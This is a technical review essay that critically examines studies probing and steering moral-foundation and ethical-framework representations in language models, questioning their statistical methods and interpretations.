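Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, compared justice with other parts of ethics in six models, which have between 4 and 72 billion parameters. They used the ETHICS benchmark, which has five categories, and trained a separate probe for each. The prompts put a different question to the model in each category:

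| Category | Question |
|---|---|
| Deontology | Should this happen, given the excuse offered? |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two scenarios is preferable? |
| Virtue | Does this behaviour reflect this trait? |
| Justice | Is this scenario just? |
| Commonsense | Is this morally acceptable? |

In Llama-3.3-70B, probes tested on their own category had accuracies ranging from about 84% for utilitarianism to 95% for virtue. Xu and colleagues then tested each probe on the other categories, at a layer about 65% of the way through the model. The deontology probe had 67% accuracy on virtue, but the commonsense probe had only 51% on justice, where chance is 50%. Xu and colleagues conclude that models do not reduce ethics to a single good–bad dimension.

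The result is weaker evidence of separate axes than it first appears. A probe for unacceptable conduct can fail to detect unjust conduct even if the two share an axis, because its accuracy depends on its threshold as well as its direction. If the justice prompts shift every hidden state to one side of the threshold, the probe will classify every scenario the same way and score about 50%, even if its direction ranks just scenarios above unjust ones.

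Reblitz-Richardson's foundation probes had this problem with narrative dilemmas. Their directions still worked but their thresholds did not, and only 61% of their classifications in OLMo-2 1B were correct. A shifted threshold would also explain why Xu and colleagues' probes assigned high confidence to wrong classifications. Measuring how well the commonsense probe ranks justice scenarios would show whether the direction itself fails to transfer.

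Some of the labels are also unrelated to a good–bad axis. In the virtue category, "yes" means that a trait fits the behaviour, and the trait can be a vice. In the utilitarianism category, the label records whether the better scenario comes first or second, an order that Xu and colleagues randomised. We should therefore not expect even a perfect good–bad probe to succeed at either task. The transfer from deontology to virtue may have little to do with ethics, since both tasks require judging whether one piece of text (an excuse or a trait) fits another.

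Xu and colleagues later ran two checks that weakened their interpretation. The probes' predictions for paraphrased scenarios correlated only weakly with their predictions for the originals, so the probes relied partly on wording. Steering the models along the probe directions shifted their answers toward option A or option B but did not make them more accurate. The probes therefore provide little evidence about whether justice and harm share an axis.

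The same study also examined whether disagreement between probes predicts inconsistent answers. It scored the conflict between the deontology and utilitarianism probes as

C = |p₁ − p₂| × min(c₁, c₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities given by the two probes, and each confidence is c = 2|p − 0.5|. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 differ by 0.7 and have confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, so the conflict is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Xu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each scenario and measured how evenly they were divided between the two options.

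| Model | Correlation between conflict and inconsistency | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.36 | 62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.32 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.29 | 200 |

These correlations mean that probe conflict accounts for 8–13% of the variation in consistency. Xu and colleagues point out that hard scenarios could cause both the conflict and the inconsistency, but they did not control for difficulty. Their results for Llama also fit poorly with their rejection of a single dimension. Nearly half of the scenarios showed no conflict in Llama, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the two categories may have partly merged into a distinction between acceptable and unacceptable.

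### Do the foundations form two groups?

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty are closer to one another than to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by comparing the average cosine similarity within the two groups with the average between them. At the eighth layer of OLMo-2 1B, the average was 0.265 within groups and 0.260 between them, a difference of only 0.005.

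There are ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three. The permutation test's p-value is the fraction of these divisions with a difference at least as large as the theory's. Even if the theory's division had the largest difference, the p-value would be 0.10. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05, so the test could not have produced a significant result, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges.

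The theory's division into individualizing and binding foundations never ranked higher than fourth at any layer. Its p-values were between 0.40 and 0.80, with a median of 0.55, as we would expect from a division chosen at random. For OLMo-2 7B, the p-values were between 0.30 and 0.90. A strong division would have ranked first at nearly every layer, so these results count against a strong division but do not rule out a weak one.

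Much of the failure comes from liberty, whose nearest neighbours at all three published layers are authority and loyalty. This would be expected if a foundation direction represents the topic of a text, because writing about oppression is usually about people in power, whether the writer defends or condemns them.

We can use the published cosines to repeat the comparison with only the original five foundations. There are ten ways to divide them into a pair and a trio, so the ranks are again out of ten.

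| Layer | Difference with liberty | Rank | Difference without liberty | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 4th | 0.034 | 1st |
| Eighth | 0.005 | 4th | 0.042 | 2nd |
| Last | 0.007 | 4th | 0.069 | 2nd |

The theory does noticeably better when liberty is left out, but the differences are still small and come from the same sentences. At the eighth and last layers, the division that beats it puts care and sanctity in one group and fairness, loyalty and authority in the other.

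Yu and colleagues did not find the theory's two groups either. In most of their models, fairness, loyalty and authority were close together, while care and sanctity were each relatively isolated. Fairness was close to loyalty and authority in both studies, even though they used different models, texts and measures. Yu and colleagues suggest that pretraining and later training both reward compliance, which may bring these three foundations closer together. Training to follow instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appears in base models.

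### Loyalty and authority

The studies agree most clearly that loyalty and authority lie close together. Yu and colleagues found them nearly merged in all 14 models, at distances between 0.06 and 0.27. In OLMo-2 1B, they had the highest cosine similarity of any pair at both the eighth layer and the last. They were also the most strongly correlated pair in the American questionnaire data that Schein and Gray cite.

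OLMo-2 1B's probes for loyalty and authority differ too much to be called "nearly merged". Even at the last layer, their cosine is 0.42, an angle of 65°. Correcting for noise with Reblitz-Richardson's resampling results would raise the cosine to roughly 0.58, or an angle of 54°, which is still a considerable difference.

The short distances that Yu and colleagues report could also mean that their directions did not carry over from vignettes to Reddit posts. In the base models, loyalty was the hardest foundation to separate from social norms, with a median distance of 0.24. The loyalty vignettes also had the most positive wording on average, and the authority vignettes the most negative. A direction computed from the difference between these two sets may partly measure sentiment, which would help separate the posts only if their sentiment differed in the same way.

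We could check this by testing the loyalty–authority direction on new vignettes. If it separated loyalty vignettes from authority vignettes well, the models would distinguish the two foundations, and the problem would lie in applying the direction to Reddit. If it failed there too, we would have much stronger evidence that the models represent the two almost identically.

### The disagreement over sanctity

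The results for sanctity seem to conflict. Yu and colleagues found it isolated in 12 of 14 models. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, for example, sanctity was 0.82 from authority, while loyalty and authority were only 0.07 apart. Reblitz-Richardson found sanctity in the same cluster as care at 10 of the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B, and calls this the most consistent pairing in both that model and OLMoE. One proposed explanation for the pairing is that care and sanctity both involve protecting something vulnerable.

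The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| | Reblitz-Richardson | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison text | A neutral match for each sentence | The other foundation in the pair |
| Hidden state | Average over all tokens | Last token |
| Direction | Probe weights | Difference of means |
| Measure | Cosine, then clustering | Distance between projected Reddit posts |
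| Layers | Each layer separately | The layer with the greatest distance |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the clustering. In OLMo-2 1B, the cosine between care and sanctity is below the average for all pairs at each of the three published layers. At the eighth layer, they are the two foundations with the lowest average cosine to the others. A clustering algorithm must assign every foundation to a cluster, so it can group two foundations that differ from the rest even if they are not very similar to each other.

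Sharing a cluster at 10 of 16 layers, or 63%, is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because random clustering can produce a similar rate. If six foundations are split at random into two clusters, any given pair ends up together 40% of the time when the clusters are equal in size and 67% of the time when one cluster has five members. With more clusters, the chance would be lower. Reblitz-Richardson reports that the pairing persisted when the neutral sentences were made differently, so it may not be due to chance. But the cosines suggest that sanctity is relatively isolated in OLMo-2 1B too.

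The choice of measure could exaggerate sanctity's isolation in the other models. The distance between two foundations depends on how far each lies from neutral text, which cosines ignore. Suppose two foundations each lie 1 unit from neutral text and have a cosine of 0.25. The distance between them is √(1 + 1 − 0.5), or about 1.2. If one of them instead lies 2 units away in the same direction, the distance rises to 2.0 but the cosine stays the same. Sanctity would therefore look more isolated in Yu and colleagues' results if sanctity text simply had a larger effect on the hidden state.

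The comparison text also matters, because only the comparison with neutral text keeps what two foundations share.

The effect of using the last token instead of an average is harder to predict. Averaging keeps more information about individual words, such as words for food and bodies in text about sanctity, so one might expect sanctity to look more isolated in OLMo-2 1B, not less. The type of direction seems to matter less for the two-group question, because Reblitz-Richardson also failed to find the theory's groups using differences of means.

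Real differences between models may still explain part of the disagreement. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B is one of the exceptions to the isolation of sanctity. In that model, sanctity was only 0.19 from care, closer than it was to most other foundations. Running both methods on the same models and sentences would show how much of the disagreement remains.

### Why one study finds the theory's hierarchy

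Karami, Zandi and Hatami (2025), in *Emergent Moral Representations in Large Language Models*, reached a conclusion more favourable to Moral Foundations Theory. In several mid-sized models, they found that linear classifiers could identify the foundations best from the middle layers. They also report a hierarchy that matches the theory, with individual foundations falling under broader groupings.

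Karami and colleagues used representational similarity analysis. This method measures how similar each pair of items is in one system, then correlates the results with the similarities of the same pairs in another system, which can be a theory, another model or a human brain. They compared the models with patterns of activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the back of the brain. The brain patterns matched the models' middle layers best, and the same layers predicted people's ratings of how wrong the acts were.

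These results are compatible with the same layers containing both separate foundations and a good–bad axis. They don't show that models and brains evaluate morality in the same way, because differences in topic could produce the same similarities in both. In any system that represents topic, stories about bodily contamination may be more similar to one another than to stories about treason.

A model can also match the theory's hierarchy without grouping the foundations. Suppose a model treats texts about the same foundation as similar and all other pairs as equally dissimilar, so it has no higher groups. Suppose also that the theory assigns a similarity of 2 to texts about the same foundation, 1 to texts about different foundations in the same group and 0 to texts in different groups. With six foundations in two equal groups and many texts about each foundation, the correlation between the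 model and the theory would be 0.80. To test for the groups, a researcher would have to leave out pairs of texts about the same foundation.

Karami and colleagues also found perpendicular dimensions for individual foundations and for the broader groupings. They used partial least squares correlation, which finds the directions in the hidden states that vary most closely with other variables, such as category labels. The standard form of this technique makes the directions perpendicular by construction. If a model distinguishes the foundations at all, the technique can also find a direction for many arbitrary groupings, such as care and sanctity against the rest.

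The difference from the other two studies could also be real. An analysis of many individual texts has more statistical power than a comparison of ten possible divisions, so it could detect a weak grouping that Reblitz-Richardson's test would miss. The theory's division of the original five foundations ranked first or second at the published layers of OLMo-2 1B, which is consistent with a weak grouping. A direct test would apply representational similarity analysis to all ten divisions and check whether the theory's division matches the models better than the other nine do.

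## Situations in which two foundations conflict

In one of Reblitz-Richardson's scenarios, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Care counts in favour of the act and authority counts against it. Suppose the relief is worth +3 and the breach of protocol −2. A model with a single good–bad number could record only the balance, +1, which it would also give to a small kindness that broke no rule. A model with a dimension for each foundation could record (3, −2), and so would represent the two considerations separately even though the two models might agree on every verdict.

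Conflicts between foundations are also informative about people. *Moral trade-offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* (2025) used a choice task that set the foundations against one another, and the task outperformed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

### Fifteen kinds of dilemma

The six foundations form 15 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 20 dilemmas for each pair, 300 in all, based on hand-written examples. Each dilemma had its own matched neutral text. For each pair, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe at every layer of OLMo-2 1B to distinguish the dilemmas from the neutral texts.

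At their best layers, the 15 probes averaged 94.2% accuracy. Each had only 16 training pairs and four test pairs, so one mistake lowers a probe's accuracy to 87.5%. We can conclude little more than that the model's hidden states distinguish dilemmas from neutral text. The more interesting question is how the 15 dilemma directions relate to the six single-foundation directions, which came from probes trained on simpler sentences.

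### The plane of two foundations

Two directions that are not parallel define a plane, which contains every possible mixture of them. If a care–authority dilemma were just care plus authority, its direction would lie in the plane of those two foundations. Reblitz-Richardson's score measures how much of it does:

S = |projection of d onto the plane|²

Here d is the dilemma direction, scaled to length 1, and its projection is the part that lies in the plane. S is 1 if d is entirely a mixture of the two foundations and 0 if d is perpendicular to both.

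For example, let the care direction be (1, 0, 0) and the authority direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). These two directions span the plane of vectors whose third number is zero. If the dilemma direction is (0.3, 0.2, 0.93), its projection onto that plane is (0.3, 0.2, 0) and S = 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13. The other 87% of its squared length lies outside the plane.

A random direction in the model's 2,048 dimensions would score about 0.001, but this is too easy a baseline, because all moral directions have something in common. A care–authority dilemma should overlap somewhat even with the plane of loyalty and sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also scored each dilemma direction against pairs of foundations that were not at stake in it:

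| Model | Score with its own two foundations | Score with two other foundations |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.118 | 0.044 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.090 | 0.032 |
| OLMoE (mixture of experts) | 0.118 | 0.045 |

In all three models, the score is about 2.7 times as high with the right foundations. The figures for the right foundations are somewhat inflated, because they come from whichever layer gave each dilemma its highest score. Averaged over all layers of OLMo-2 1B, the score is 0.091 with the right foundations and 0.039 otherwise, and the confidence interval for the gap is 0.037 to 0.069. So the dilemma directions contain some information about which foundations are at stake.

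It is easier to judge the size of this effect if we convert the scores to cosines. If d has the same cosine, p, with both foundations, and the foundations have a cosine of c with each other, then

S = 2p² / (1 + c)

With c = 0.26, a score of 0.118 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.27 with each of the two foundations in conflict, and a score of 0.044 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.17 with each of the others. A care–authority dilemma is therefore about as similar to care as one foundation is to another.

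Vocabulary probably explains some of the effect, since the scores already differ at the first layer (0.066 against 0.031), by about half as much as at the last layer (0.099 against 0.033). Words like "protocol" could occur both in the dilemmas that involve authority and in the simpler sentences about authority.

Dilemmas that share a foundation also have more similar directions. The effect was positive at every layer and largest at the fourteenth, where the mean cosine between two dilemma directions was 0.273 if the dilemmas shared a foundation and 0.196 if they did not. When Reblitz-Richardson shuffled the dilemmas' labels 10,000 times, a difference this large almost never appeared (p = 0.0001). Still, most of the similarity between dilemmas does not depend on which foundations they involve.

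### The other 88%

In OLMo-2 1B, about 88% of the average dilemma direction lies outside the plane spanned by its two foundations. Adding the other four foundations raises the score averaged over layers only from 0.091 to 0.109.

Reblitz-Richardson reads the remainder as a representation of the conflict itself, made up of features such as tension and the framing of a trade-off, but also suggests that much of it is a difference in style between plain sentences about one foundation and narrative dilemmas. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered all 21 directions, the six foundations formed one group, apart from the dilemmas. The separation disappeared when the directions were reduced to their components along the foundations, so it comes from the remainder, but it could reflect either the conflict or the difference in style.

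A large remainder also appears without conflict. In OLMo-2 7B, the care directions from the vignettes and from the original sentences had a cosine of 0.19, so about 96% of the squared length of one (1 − 0.19²) lies outside the other. An 88% remainder is therefore not surprising for directions that come from a new set of texts, and we don't need a special representation of conflict to explain it.

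Estimation noise must also account for part of the remainder. Each dilemma probe was trained on only 32 texts, half as many as a foundation probe. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs, 239 of the 240 directions (15 dilemmas at 16 layers) had an average cosine above 0.7 with the original. If the measured directions have a cosine of 0.7–0.8 with the true ones, error makes up 36–51% of their squared length, and almost none of it would fall in the plane of the two foundation directions. The foundation directions are noisy too, and by a rough calculation, even a dilemma that was a perfect mixture of its two foundations would score only 0.4 or 0.5. The measured 0.118 is well below that, so noise does not explain the whole remainder.

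The similarities between dilemmas suggest that the remainder contains some ordinary information about the foundations. If every dilemma direction were the sum of its two foundation directions, dilemmas that share a foundation would have a cosine of about 0.7 and other dilemmas about 0.4, a gap of 0.3. At the fourteenth layer, only 9% of the average dilemma direction lies in the plane of its two foundation directions, so the plane should contribute a gap of about 0.09 × 0.3, or 0.03, but the measured gap was 0.076. Dilemmas about authority apparently resemble one another in ways that the authority probe did not detect, perhaps because many take place in hospitals, offices or armies.

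To isolate the effect of conflict, we would need stories in the same style in which the two foundations agree. For example, a nurse might relieve a patient's pain by following protocol. If a probe trained on such stories also left 88% of its direction unexplained, conflict would not account for the remainder.

### Equal weights and unmade decisions

Reblitz-Richardson argues that the model has not resolved the conflict, mainly on the grounds that both foundations contribute about equally. The balance ratio is the fraction of the projection that comes from the first foundation, so 0.5 means equal contributions. The mean ratio was 0.486 in OLMo-2 1B and 0.455 in OLMo-2 7B. In the smaller model, 14 of the 15 dilemmas had ratios between 0.40 and 0.58. The exception was fairness–sanctity, at 0.335, where sanctity dominated. Reblitz-Richardson infers that the model represents both competing claims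 at once and that understanding a moral disagreement may come before judging it.

The ratio depends on which foundation comes first. Because the two foundation directions overlap, Reblitz-Richardson removes from the second whatever it shares with the first, a step called Gram–Schmidt orthogonalization. In the numerical example, when care comes first, authority becomes (0, 1, 0), and the contributions are 0.3 for care and 0.2 for authority. When authority comes first, they are 0.12 for care and 0.34 for authority, so the same dilemma now seems to be mostly about authority instead of care.

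The real foundations overlap less, so the distortion is smaller. The cosine between them is 0.26, so a dilemma equally close to both would have a ratio of about 0.57, or 0.63 if the ratio uses squared lengths. A mean of 0.486 therefore implies a fairly balanced dilemma that is slightly closer to the second foundation, with cosines of roughly 0.24 and 0.30.

However, a balance of this kind is what we would expect even from a model that had already reached a verdict. The probes learned to separate dilemmas from neutral text, and both foundations are at stake in every dilemma of a given type. Suppose that a hidden state has one number for care as a topic, one for authority as a topic and one for the verdict:

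| Text | Care as a topic | Authority as a topic | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse breaks protocol to end a patient's agony | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Nurse breaks protocol to spare a patient a mild headache | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Neutral sentence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the neutral sentence's vector from the average of the two dilemma vectors gives (3, 3, 0). This direction weights the two foundations equally and has no verdict component, although the model produced a verdict in both cases.

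Reblitz-Richardson averaged over all the tokens in a text, which could produce the same appearance. If the tokens around "agony" represented only care and those around "protocol" only authority, their average would contain both, even if no single hidden state did. The part that all six foundations share would also push the ratio towards balance, since it contributes equally to any pair. A ratio for pairs of foundations that are not at stake would help measure this effect, but the study does not report one.

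These base models also were not asked for a verdict. They read a finished account of what somebody did. In a different setting, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a linear probe on a reasoning model's hidden states to predict whether it would decide to call an external tool. The probe sometimes predicted the decision correctly before the model wrote its first word of reasoning.

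Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, did something similar for conflicts between values in instruction-tuned models. For example, a request for help with removing a wasp nest without a professional sets helpfulness against harmlessness. They give each value a loading, which is a weight on a shared set of directions, and predict the outcome from the difference between two loadings. In the simplest version, every conflict uses a single shared axis:

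margin = (λ₁ − λ₂) × (position of the hidden state on the axis)

A positive margin favours the first value, and a negative margin favours the second. Che and Wu tested this axis on three sizes of Qwen2.5, adjusting its weight for each conflict, and read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The reading correctly ranked a response that respected a stated priority between the values against one that broke it 79–88% of the time. A classifier that used only the words was correct 68–70% of the time.

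So a number that behaves like a balance between the two claims can be present before the model answers. The model may still represent the claims separately, because a readout trained to predict the outcome would not necessarily recover them. All three conflicts also involved helpfulness or autonomy, whereas conflicts between foundations are more like those between two protective values, such as honesty and privacy. In a related test, Che and Wu found that a shared axis worked less well for conflicts between protective values.

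### Separating a kept conflict from a summed verdict

A better experiment would vary the strength of each claim independently. Psychologists do something related with process dissociation, a procedure that *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* applies to moral dilemmas. It estimates the contributions of two inclinations by comparing cases where they favour the same answer with cases where they favour different ones. For the nurse, four versions of the story could look like this:

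| What the nurse does | Care | Authority | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends severe agony by breaking a serious safety rule | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Eases mild discomfort by skipping a minor formality | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Ends severe agony by skipping a minor formality | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| Eases mild discomfort by breaking a serious safety rule | 2 | −4 | −2 |

The first two stories have the same balance between care and authority, but both claims are much stronger in the first. A researcher could train one probe to measure the strength of the care claim, using stories in which only care is at stake, and train another for authority in the same way. The researcher would then apply both probes to the conflict stories, at the last token before the model gives a verdict. If the model represents the two claims separately, the care probe should score the first story well above the second and should respond little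 to the seriousness of the rule. If the model represents only the balance, the care probe should give both stories the same score, and a more serious breach should lower that score just as less relief would.

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) used a similar design to study the distinction between rules and consequences. Shi asked three instruction-tuned models whether acts were acceptable. Each question mentioned either a rule or the act's consequences, and both kinds of question were balanced between acceptable and unacceptable acts. In Qwen2.5 7B, positions along one direction had a correlation of 0.90 with the kind of question and 0.03 with acceptability. For another direction, the correlations were 0.02 and 0.86. A single scale of strictness could not produce both sets of correlations.

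Shi's results also show how wording can mislead such an experiment. The acceptability probe was right 100% of the time on the main test set, while the model's own answers were right only 61% of the time, so the probe may have relied on features of the source texts. On newly written questions, the probe for the kind of question was 59% accurate, while a simple keyword detector was 75% accurate. In the nurse stories, a probe could respond to words such as "agony" and "serious" without measuring any moral claim. The stories should therefore convey severity through context, and the probes should have to outperform a classifier that uses only the words.

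When the measurement is taken also matters, because a model could represent both claims separately in its middle layers and combine them later. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) traced how a model chose between earning points and avoiding described pain. Whether a prompt described pain or pleasure could be decoded from the earliest layers examined, and the paper tentatively suggests that the model combined this information with the points while reading the options. *Before the Choice* (2026) looked for a signal of the rejected option while a model solved a puzzle with two possible actions. Its decoder could read the chosen continuation but found no additional signal for the rejected one, though this result is exploratory and another kind of decoder might find one.

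Even if both claims can be read from the model just before the verdict, the model may not use them separately. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports that, in 13 open models, ethical frameworks such as deontology and utilitarianism had distinct directions, but these could partly substitute for one another in their effects on the models' judgments. The nurse experiment would therefore also need an intervention, such as weakening the authority claim inside the model and then asking it how much the nurse helped and whether she acted rightly. If the model uses the claims separately, the verdict should become more favourable while the rating of her help stays the same.

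## Steering along one foundation and watching the others

Steering can show whether a model uses its foundation directions when it answers. If adding the care direction changes answers about care, the direction has some influence on them. To find out whether care is separate from the other foundations, the researcher also has to measure how the same steering affects answers about fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

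### Why the off-target effects matter

The results form a table of cross-effects, with a row for each vector added and a column for each score measured. Here are two invented outcomes for care and loyalty:

| Vector added | Care score, separate foundations | Loyalty score, separate foundations | Care score, one axis | Loyalty score, one axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
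| Loyalty | 0 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

In both outcomes, the care vector raises the care score and the loyalty vector raises the loyalty score, so only the off-target effects differ. With one axis, each effect is the strength of the vector (3 for care and 2 for loyalty) times the sensitivity of the score (0.2 for care and 0.1 for loyalty). The care vector therefore raises the care score by 0.6 and the loyalty score by 0.3, while the loyalty vector raises them by 0.4 and 0.2. These two rows are proportional, so 0.6 × 0.2 equals 0.3 × 0.4.

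A single row can make a vector look selective when it isn't. Even with one axis, the care vector moves the care score twice as much as the loyalty score, because the care score is easier to move. The loyalty vector also moves the care score twice as much as the loyalty score, so we need both rows to see that neither vector is selective.

Random directions are needed as a control, because a large enough push in any direction can disturb a model's answers. But most random directions have little to do with anything the model uses, so outperforming them shows only that a direction matters. To show that the care vector is specific to care, researchers have to show that it raises the care score more than an equally strong loyalty vector does.

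What steering should do also depends on the kind of vector. In the toy model with numbers for goodness, fairness and care, subtracting the numbers for bad conduct from those for good conduct gives (4, 0, 0) for both fairness and care, so the two vectors would have identical effects. Adding the foundation directions, (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), would change fairness and care separately. The same model could therefore seem to have one moral axis or several, depending on which vectors the researcher added.

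### Virtue vectors in Llama-3.1-8B

In *The Straight and Narrow*, Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) computed a good-minus-bad vector for each foundation by subtracting the average hidden state of vice sentences from that of virtue sentences at layer 17. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the sentences in pairs that begin the same way, with one ending in a virtue and the other in a vice. In one pair, the narrator at an animal shelter either volunteers out of compassion or ignores the animals out of apathy.

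They then added twice this vector to the model's hidden states. This is a large change, since adding it once would already move the average hidden state for vice sentences to the average for virtue sentences. In the toy model, adding it twice moves the hidden state for copying from (−2, 3, 0) to (6, 3, 0), far past the hidden state for refusing to copy, (2, 3, 0).

The researchers measured the effects with a probe trained to sort sentences into ten classes, a virtue and a vice for each foundation. The probe was right 65.6% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The care vector raised the probe's score for care-virtue by 0.113 and lowered its score for care-vice by 0.118. The sanctity vector raised sanctity-virtue by 0.313 and lowered sanctity-vice by 0.188. The vectors also changed scores for foundations they didn't target. The fairness and loyalty vectors both raised authority-virtue,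 and every vector lowered sanctity-vice.

These results fit neither a single good–bad axis nor five completely separate scales. Separate scales would not produce the off-target effects, which again connect fairness, loyalty and authority. Those three foundations also lay close together in most of the models that Yu and colleagues studied. However, the probe could cause some of the overlap. It often confused authority with loyalty, and it gave authority-virtue sentences an average probability of only 0.49 for the correct class. If the probe cannot distinguish loyal conduct from obedient conduct, a vector that makes a sentence more loyal will also raise its authority score.

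Sanctity-vice fell every time. Hu and colleagues call it a "universal negative pole" and suggest that all virtue involves distance from degradation, but there are simpler explanations for the falls. The vocabulary of this class includes "filth", "obscene" and "depraved", so any vector towards pleasant language might lower its score. Sanctity-vice may also have fallen every time partly because it started with a higher probability. The probe's ten probabilities must add up to 1, so when one rises, others have to fall, and a class with a probability of 0.02 cannot fall by 0.1.

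The probe results are also weaker evidence of causation than they seem. Adding 2v to the hidden state changes the probe's raw score for a class, w · h + b, by exactly 2(w · v), regardless of the sentence or what the later layers do. If the probe reads layer 17, where the vectors come from, the experiment measures only how well the vectors align with the probe's weights, and the result would be the same even if the model never used these directions.

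The cosine similarities between the five vectors would test the one-axis view most directly, since they should be near 1 if that view is correct. Hu and colleagues do not report these similarities, nor did they steer with random directions.

### What the steered model wrote

Llama's own writing provides better evidence that the vectors affect its output. Hu and colleagues had the model continue neutral openings, such as an elderly woman dropping her groceries, and GPT-5 classified each continuation as virtuous, vicious or neutral. The table gives the percentage of virtuous continuations:

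| Vector | Subtracted twice | No steering | Added twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 20% | 65% | 92% |
| Sanctity | 17% | 65% | 90% |
| Authority | 17% | 55% | 87% |
| Fairness | 14% | 36% | 76% |
| Loyalty | 17% | 58% | 61% |

Most of these effects are large, but the loyalty vector barely increased virtuous continuations. Their share peaked at 69% when Hu and colleagues added the vector once, then fell as neutral continuations became more common. So the paper's claim that virtuous responses surpass 85% across foundations is wrong for fairness and loyalty.

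GPT-5 judged only whether a continuation was good or bad, not which foundation it concerned. The published examples pair each vector with an opening about that vector's own foundation. The experiment therefore could not show whether the care vector, given an opening about defending the nation, would have produced the same patriotic continuation as the loyalty vector.

A vector for pleasant emotion could plausibly produce the same effects in many of the examples. When a teacher reminds the class of the rules, subtracting the authority vector makes the narrator angry, and adding it makes the narrator grateful. In the example set at a historic temple, subtracting the sanctity vector produces disgust at the smell, and adding it produces a remark about the serene atmosphere.

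Hu and colleagues also had the model describe each vector by inserting it into a prompt that asked for the most relevant moral keyword or ethical principle. The fairness and authority vectors both produced "justice". The sanctity vector produced the principles of doing good and avoiding harm, which sound more like care. Hu and colleagues take these answers as confirmation that the vectors encode their intended foundations, but the answers for authority and sanctity suggest something more general. Since the prompt asked for a moral term, even an unrelated vector might have produced one.

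### One averaged vector or a changing mixture

If the five vectors were nearly the same, their average should work about as well as any one of them. Hu and colleagues tried both single vectors and the average of all five to make the model refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The improvements were similar and limited.

A mixture of virtue vectors that depends on the request worked better. Hu and colleagues used the probe to estimate the probability of each vice, then subtracted a threshold of 0.2 to get the weight of the corresponding virtue vector, with a weight of zero for probabilities below the threshold. If the estimated probabilities are 0.5 for care-vice and 0.3 for loyalty-vice, the weights before scaling are 0.3 for the care vector and 0.1 for the loyalty vector.

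They explain the improvement by pointing to conflicts between foundations. A son who kills the man who robbed his mother may be showing loyalty while violating care, so always adding the loyalty vector could encourage revenge. This is plausible, but the mixture, unlike the average, also adds nothing when the probe detects no vice. Even if all five vectors were identical, the method would still steer the model toward virtue more strongly on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Applying the same threshold to the averaged vector would show whether the mixing itself helps.

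### Questionnaire scores in 14 models

Yu and colleagues instead steered with foundation directions, which they computed by comparing vignettes about each foundation with breaches of social norms. They measured the effects with Atari and colleagues' second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. For each item, they computed the model's average rating from the probabilities it assigned to the numbers 1 to 5.

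The push ranged from −20% to +20% of a hidden state's typical length, in seven steps. Yu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the changes in score at each layer. They counted a layer as valid if the slope was positive, the line explained at least 90% of the variation and the result was statistically significant. They then chose the valid layer with the steepest slope per unit of push. They found a valid layer for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation.

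Yu and colleagues found a positive result in 68 of 70 cases, all except care and authority in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B. The selection of layers makes this rate hard to interpret. A small push in any direction often produces a roughly linear change, which is as likely to be positive as negative if the direction is random. If a model's layers behaved so similarly that they amounted to only five independent coin tosses, a random direction would still give a positive result in at least one layer 31 times in 32, or 97% of the time, which is also the rate they found. They report no control that puts random directions through the same selection, so we can't tell how impressive their result is.

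The effects also varied greatly in size. The reported slopes imply that the strongest steering changed the target score by about 0.5 points on the five-point scale in the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, but by only 0.03 in the base version. Instruction tuning also made Llama-3.1-8B more responsive, but it made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive.

The more serious gap is that Yu and colleagues report only the score for the foundation they steer. When they steer with the care vector, for example, they report the care score but not the other four. A vector that simply made higher numbers more likely would raise all five. The reported results therefore don't show whether the foundations have separate effects, even though the model must have answered the questionnaire items needed to calculate the missing scores.

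### Steering with ten sparse features

Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to break the foundation vectors into smaller parts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few of many thousands of directions, called features. Features are often easier to interpret than whole hidden states. For example, some of the features that Yu and colleagues linked to care respond to descriptions of physical suffering, and others respond to emotional distress.

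In each of four models, the researchers took the ten features most closely aligned with each foundation's vector and steered with the sum of their directions. The summed features changed the target score more than the original vector did in 17 of 20 combinations of model and foundation. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, they changed the authority and loyalty scores, which the original vectors had barely affected.

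This shows that a small set of features can change the answers, but it isn't independent evidence of separate foundations. Yu and colleagues chose the features for their similarity to the original vectors, so a component shared by all five vectors could have influenced all five selections. Steering with the features also lowered the Llama model's accuracy on a general knowledge test by up to 3.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the original vector at the same relative strength.

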